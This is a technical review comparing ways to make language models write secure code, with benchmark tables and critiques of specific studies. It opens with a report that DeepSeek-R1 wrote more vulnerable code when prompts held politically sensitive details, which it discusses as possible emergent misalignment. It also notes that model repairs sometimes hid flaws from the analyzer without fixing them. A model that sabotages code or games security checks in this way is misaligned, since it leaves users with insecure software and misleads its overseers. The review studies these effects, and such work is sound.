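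A model's behavior outside programming may also affect the code it writes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt contained politically sensitive details irrelevant to the task. The share of vulnerable programs was 19 percent without such details and 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

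CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had this side effect, as a form of emergent misalignment. The experiment shows that irrelevant words can change the vulnerability rate, but it doesn't establish why. CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training data and found no evidence that anyone had planted the behavior. Unfamiliar wording might also account for some of the 8-point increase, since SVEN lost about as many points when GPT-4o turned the comments in a program into informal questions.

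Testing CrowdStrike's explanation would require versions of the model from before and after the political training, and prompts with equally unusual but politically neutral details. The explanation would be much more convincing if only the later version responded to the political terms and the neutral details had no effect.

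## Preference training compared with other ways to get secure code

Besides preference training, a developer can make a model's code safer by asking for secure code in the prompt, steering the choice of tokens during generation, or having the model repair code that an analyzer has flagged. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares a security prompt with two training methods on the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. SafeCoder learns from secure/insecure pairs, and PurpCode uses reinforcement learning. The paper also tests OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with a security prompt and, separately, with tools for running its code.

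### Knowing the rules and applying them

Before testing any code, Patir and colleagues checked whether the models knew the rules of secure programming. They used a language model to turn 456 rules from OWASP and CERT, two public sources of secure-coding guidelines, into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it and when it is relevant.

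Qwen, its two trained versions and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini averaged between 86 and 97 percent on each set of rules. SafeCoder scored within one point of the original Qwen, and PurpCode scored slightly lower on the OWASP rules, at 93.7 against 95.5 percent. In a human check of 100 questions, the answer key was correct for 93, so scores in the mid-nineties may be about as high as a model can get on this test. All four models did worst when asked why breaking a rule in C or C++ is dangerous.

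Their code was much less reliable. The table gives the share of programs that work and the share that also withstand the benchmark's attacks. In the "self-critique" rows, the model reviews its own program and rewrites it.

| Model and method | CWEval: works | Works and secure | BaxBench: works | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| with security prompt | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
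| with self-critique | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| with SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| with PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| with security prompt | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| with self-critique | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| with tools | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

Each model wrote only one program per task, so many of these differences mean little. On CWEval's 119 tasks, Qwen solved 49 securely without help, 51 with the security prompt and 48 with SafeCoder, and another run could easily reverse that order. PurpCode solved 36 securely. Its working programs were about as secure as the original model's, but it wrote 21 fewer working programs, so its lower score came from weaker general programming ability.

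SafeCoder's gain on BaxBench is harder to dismiss. It produced 33 secure, working applications out of 392, compared with 15 for the original model. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the tasks were independent, but they are not fully independent because BaxBench repeats 28 applications in 14 web frameworks. An appendix to the paper gives SafeCoder's score as 4.8 percent, or 19 applications, although the breakdown by programming language supports the higher figure. About 13 of the 18 additional applications came from better security and the rest from a higher share of working code. Self-critique produced 29 secure applications without training.

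The security prompt helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval. With it, 20 tasks began to pass the security test and six stopped passing (p = 0.009). The tools, which were a file system, a command line and a development environment, helped even more, raising the number of tasks solved securely from 72 to 109. The model received no results from the benchmark's attacks. Patir and colleagues attribute the improvement to better software construction, but that explains only part of it. If the secure share of working programs had stayed the same, the increase in working programs would have accounted for about 10 of the 37 additional tasks. The rest came from better security, perhaps because the model could run and revise its code.

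The BaxBench results may underestimate the gain from tools. With tools, the OpenAI model wrote no working Ruby applications, although it had solved about a third of the Ruby tasks without them, so the setup may have failed for that language. The study doesn't show that tools generally work better than training, because it tested tools only on the OpenAI model and training only on Qwen.

Patir and colleagues describe the difference between what models know and what they write as a "knowledge-actuation gap". They measure it by subtracting the share of secure, working programs from the quiz score, and the gap averages 48 points on CWEval and 73 on BaxBench. The size of this gap has no clear meaning, since recognizing a right answer is much easier than writing a whole application. Individual failures are more informative. SafeCoder's model put user input into a web page without escaping it, although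 it could answer questions about escaping. In a task that risked HTTP response splitting, training had led the model to check the input, but only for valid text encoding. Line breaks pass that check, so the attack still worked.

### Prompts written by hand

A security prompt takes almost no effort to add and can be used with any model, but its effect varies. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested five models on 50 programming tasks, with and without instructions to follow security best practices. The instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8 to 60.8 percent, a difference of 10 programs out of 250. Mistral Large's share fell by 12 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose by 2.

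This result may understate what prompts can do. About half of the flagged programs were in C, and the instructions made almost no difference to memory allocation errors. A typical flagged line was `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory without checking whether the multiplication overflows. The scoring tool assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but 64-bit systems usually do this calculation with 64 bits, so some flagged programs may be safe there. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool, and they did not test whether the programs worked.

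The models in that test were also older than GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which gained 12 points in exploit tests when given a security prompt. Qwen2.5, another older model, gained less than 2. Security prompts may therefore help more as models get better at following instructions, though two studies with different tasks and judges can't establish this.

More specific security prompts can leave fewer programs working. When Patir and colleagues named the relevant security rules in the prompt, the secure share of working programs rose by 12.4 points, but the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell by 1.1. Self-critique also caused some programs to fail. For a task that required the command `ls -l`, Qwen wrote its own code to list the directory, which prevented command injection but produced the wrong output. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini replaced the requested encryption mode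 with a stronger one that the test could not decrypt. A developer might welcome that change in a new project, but it would break a program that exchanges data with existing software.

Self-critique also depends on the model recognizing its own mistakes. Blain and Noiseux showed the models 89 vulnerable programs that the models had written, and the models called 70 of them vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 often flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function.

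### Prompts optimized by a search

Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, search for a security prompt automatically. The method resembles adversarial training, but it changes the prompt instead of the weights:

1. **Find failures.** A language model writes ordinary programming requests based on common weaknesses. SecureForge keeps the ones that lead the target model to write code that Semgrep flags.
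2. **Multiply them.** It rephrases each request repeatedly, starting each time from the latest accepted version and favoring versions that often produce flagged code. This yields about 80,000 requests.
3. **Rewrite the prompt.** An optimizer called GEPA gives a language model the flagged programs and asks it to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. The optimizer keeps the prompts that lead to the fewest warnings.

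On new tasks, the optimized prompts reduced the rate of flagged programs by up to 48 percent, while the share of programs that passed their tests stayed about the same. The prompts also helped on 203 tasks adapted from real coding sessions. They did not reduce code injection (CWE-94) or missing authentication (CWE-306). Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication requires design decisions that a single file may not capture.

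Semgrep both provided the optimizer's feedback and measured the results, so the reduction may partly reflect code that avoids Semgrep's patterns without being more secure. The handwritten prompts used for comparison were also weak. The one labeled "secure" told the model to write production code and turn off debugging output, but didn't include the word "secure". A more detailed handwritten prompt might have come closer to the optimized one.

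SecureForge doesn't need access to a model's weights, but a prompt optimized for one model may not work for another. Einstein and colleagues report an average cost of $150 for the prompt search, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750. Either amount is small for a company, and later requests only need to include the longer prompt.

### Repair guided by an analyzer

A developer can also run an analyzer on the model's code and pass the warnings back to the model. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* compares several ways to do this. In its own method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. When Semgrep raises a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

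On the 73 tasks in RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs from 52.5 to 64.4 percent, as judged by a language model. It generated 1.7 times as many tokens as the unguided model. FDSP, which has the model write and test several complete repairs, reached 66.2 percent with 9.8 times as many tokens. Self-critique without any analyzer reached 63.5 percent with 18.3 times as many. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on static analysis. The study did not test a plain security prompt, which might have achieved some of the same gain with far fewer tokens.

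None of the methods significantly improved either of the two Qwen2.5 models. These models could sometimes make a local substitution, such as replacing an XML parser with a safer one. When a fix required restructuring the code, they often removed the flagged part and failed to build a working replacement.

A mistaken warning can also make a good model break its own program. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, but one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. As a result, steering lowered the share of DeepSeek's applications that were both working and secure from 38.9 to 28.6 percent.

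The study also found that warnings can disappear without the code becoming secure. On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek's share of working programs without warnings by 47 points, but its share of working, secure programs by only 12. About half of the working programs that the analyzers flagged were already secure, so hidden flaws don't explain the whole gap. However, in 9 to 12 percent of the cases where a warning interrupted generation on RiskyPy, the final program worked and no longer triggered that warning but was still insecure. Some of these programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw. In the others, the repair made the vulnerability harder for the analyzer to find, which could leave a developer worse off.

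### Steering tokens and changing weights

Constrained decoding, which Fu and colleagues proposed, requires or forbids particular code as the model generates it. It can work even when the model hasn't learned the security rule, but somebody has to write the constraint. A constraint can require a call to `markupsafe.escape`, but a rule that customers may see only their own invoices is hard to express as a list of tokens. A program can also include the required code and still not be useful, as Dai and colleagues showed with the function that no longer created any files. Patir and colleagues describe a later system, SCodeGen, that applies several constraints with almost no delay.

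Contrastive decoding needs no handwritten rules. It compares two sets of token scores, one of them oriented toward security, and raises the probability of tokens that score relatively higher in the security-oriented set. For example, if `await` is 35 times as likely as `markupsafe` in the original model, raising `markupsafe` by a factor of 40 relative to `await` makes the safe call slightly more likely than `await`. CoSec takes the security scores from a small second model trained on vulnerable and fixed code, while SCoDE trains a matrix that modifies the main model's own scores. Both need secure/insecure pairs for training but leave the main model's weights unchanged.

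Task vectors do change the weights, using simple arithmetic. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* calculates new weights from those of the original model, a copy trained on secure code and a copy trained on vulnerable code:

$$W=W_{base}+(W_{sec}-W_{base})-1.5\,(W_{vul}-W_{base})$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and the secure copy moves it to 0.56. If the vulnerable copy moves it to 0.46, the result is 0.62. If the vulnerable copy moves it to 0.54, the two changes cancel and the result is 0.50. The method therefore works best when the copies change the weights in opposite directions. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies mostly changed in the same direction, presumably because both were learning to write the same kinds of program. Copies trained with Localized Preference Optimization (LPO) differed much more.

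With the best settings for each model, task vectors from supervised training raised secure-pass@1 by an average of 10 percent over the original models, while those from LPO raised it by 36 percent. The strongest version of the method therefore extends preference training rather than offering an alternative to it.

The paper also compares earlier methods on 17 tasks from CodeGuard+. The table gives secure-pass@1, with CodeQL as the judge of security.

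| Model | Untrained | CoSec | SCoDE | SVEN | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 49.4% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 69.4% | 64.5% | 74.8% |

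On average, CoSec made no difference, SCoDE and SVEN each added about 4 points, SafeCoder added 11 and task vectors added 18. Each task accounts for almost 6 points, and the models wrote their 100 programs per task with little randomness, so a difference of a few points can come from a single task. The researchers also appear to have chosen the factor of 1.5 from results on these same tasks, which favors their own method. SafeCoder's gain here is consistent with its lack of improvement on CWEval because the tests differ. These tasks cover nine of the weaknesses SafeCoder was trained on and use an analyzer to judge security, while CWEval covers 31 weaknesses and uses attacks.

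Model editing does not use a preference loss. For each of 710 security fixes, *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* gives the model the code just before the fix and the secure continuation. An algorithm called UltraEdit then calculates a small weight change that makes the continuation more likely. This takes 50 to 100 seconds even for a model with 8 billion parameters. The three editing methods in the study often raised security rates on the edited weaknesses by 15 to 25 percent, but the gains did not transfer reliably to other weaknesses.

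Editing also damaged ordinary programming ability. To repair it, the researchers added a second stage, SafeEdit, that trains on working code while limiting changes to the edited behavior. Models solved 12 to 16 percentage points more HumanEval problems with SafeEdit than with UltraEdit, a rough measure of the ability lost in the first stage. Editing is therefore a faster method only if the repair stage is also quick.

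### Choosing and combining methods

The methods differ in what a developer must control and in what each request costs.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of each request | Weaknesses covered | Effect on working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Weights | Unchanged | Mainly those in the pairs | Ranges from gains to large losses |
| Short security prompt | Prompt | A few more tokens | Those the model knows | Little change |
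| Optimized prompt | Prompt | A longer prompt | Mainly those the analyzer flags | Little change |
| Self-critique | Prompt | Up to 18 times the tokens | Those the model knows | Often a large loss |
| Analyzer-guided repair | Prompt | 0.9 to 24 times the tokens | Those the analyzer flags | Large loss when warnings conflict with the task |
| Constrained decoding | Token probabilities | Little change in the fastest version | Those with a written constraint | Can remove required features |
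| CoSec | Token probabilities and a second model | 2 to 3 times the waiting time | Mainly those in the pairs | Some loss |
| Model editing | Weights | Unchanged | Mainly those in the edits | Large loss without a repair stage |

A developer who publishes an open-weight model and wants it to write safer code by default has to change its weights, because users choose their own prompts and decoding software. Training also suits small models that complete code as a programmer types, because there is no time for several rounds of repair. Such models are often too weak to benefit much from prompts or warnings. But training may not work either, since SafeCoder did not help Qwen on CWEval.

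For developers who use a capable model through an API, a security prompt is usually a better choice than training, which may not be available. They can test a prompt in an afternoon and remove it if it causes problems, whereas they would have to repeat the training whenever they adopted a new base model. Switching to a different model may also help more than any of these methods. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini solved 72 CWEval tasks securely with no security measures, compared with 51 for Qwen's best result. Project-specific rules, such as who may see an invoice, belong in the prompt or in files the model can read.

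Some combinations do better than either method alone. Combining SafeEdit with CoSec improved security when the model sampled with more randomness, and preserved most of its ability to write working code. Einstein and colleagues added a step in which Semgrep reports errors and the model tries again. A few attempts with the optimized prompt left fewer flagged tasks than 30 attempts with the ordinary prompts, though the evaluation again relied on Semgrep. SecureForge's software can also turn the failures it finds into secure/insecure pairs, so a developer with access to the weights could use the same search for preference training.

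Patir and colleagues did not test SafeCoder together with a security prompt, which is probably the most useful combination for developers of open models. The benefits may overlap. If training and a prompt each fix 14 tasks, together they could fix 28 different tasks or only the same 14. Either method could also interfere with the other and leave fewer working programs. Testing this would require running the same model with and without training, each with and without the prompt, and generating many programs per task instead of one.
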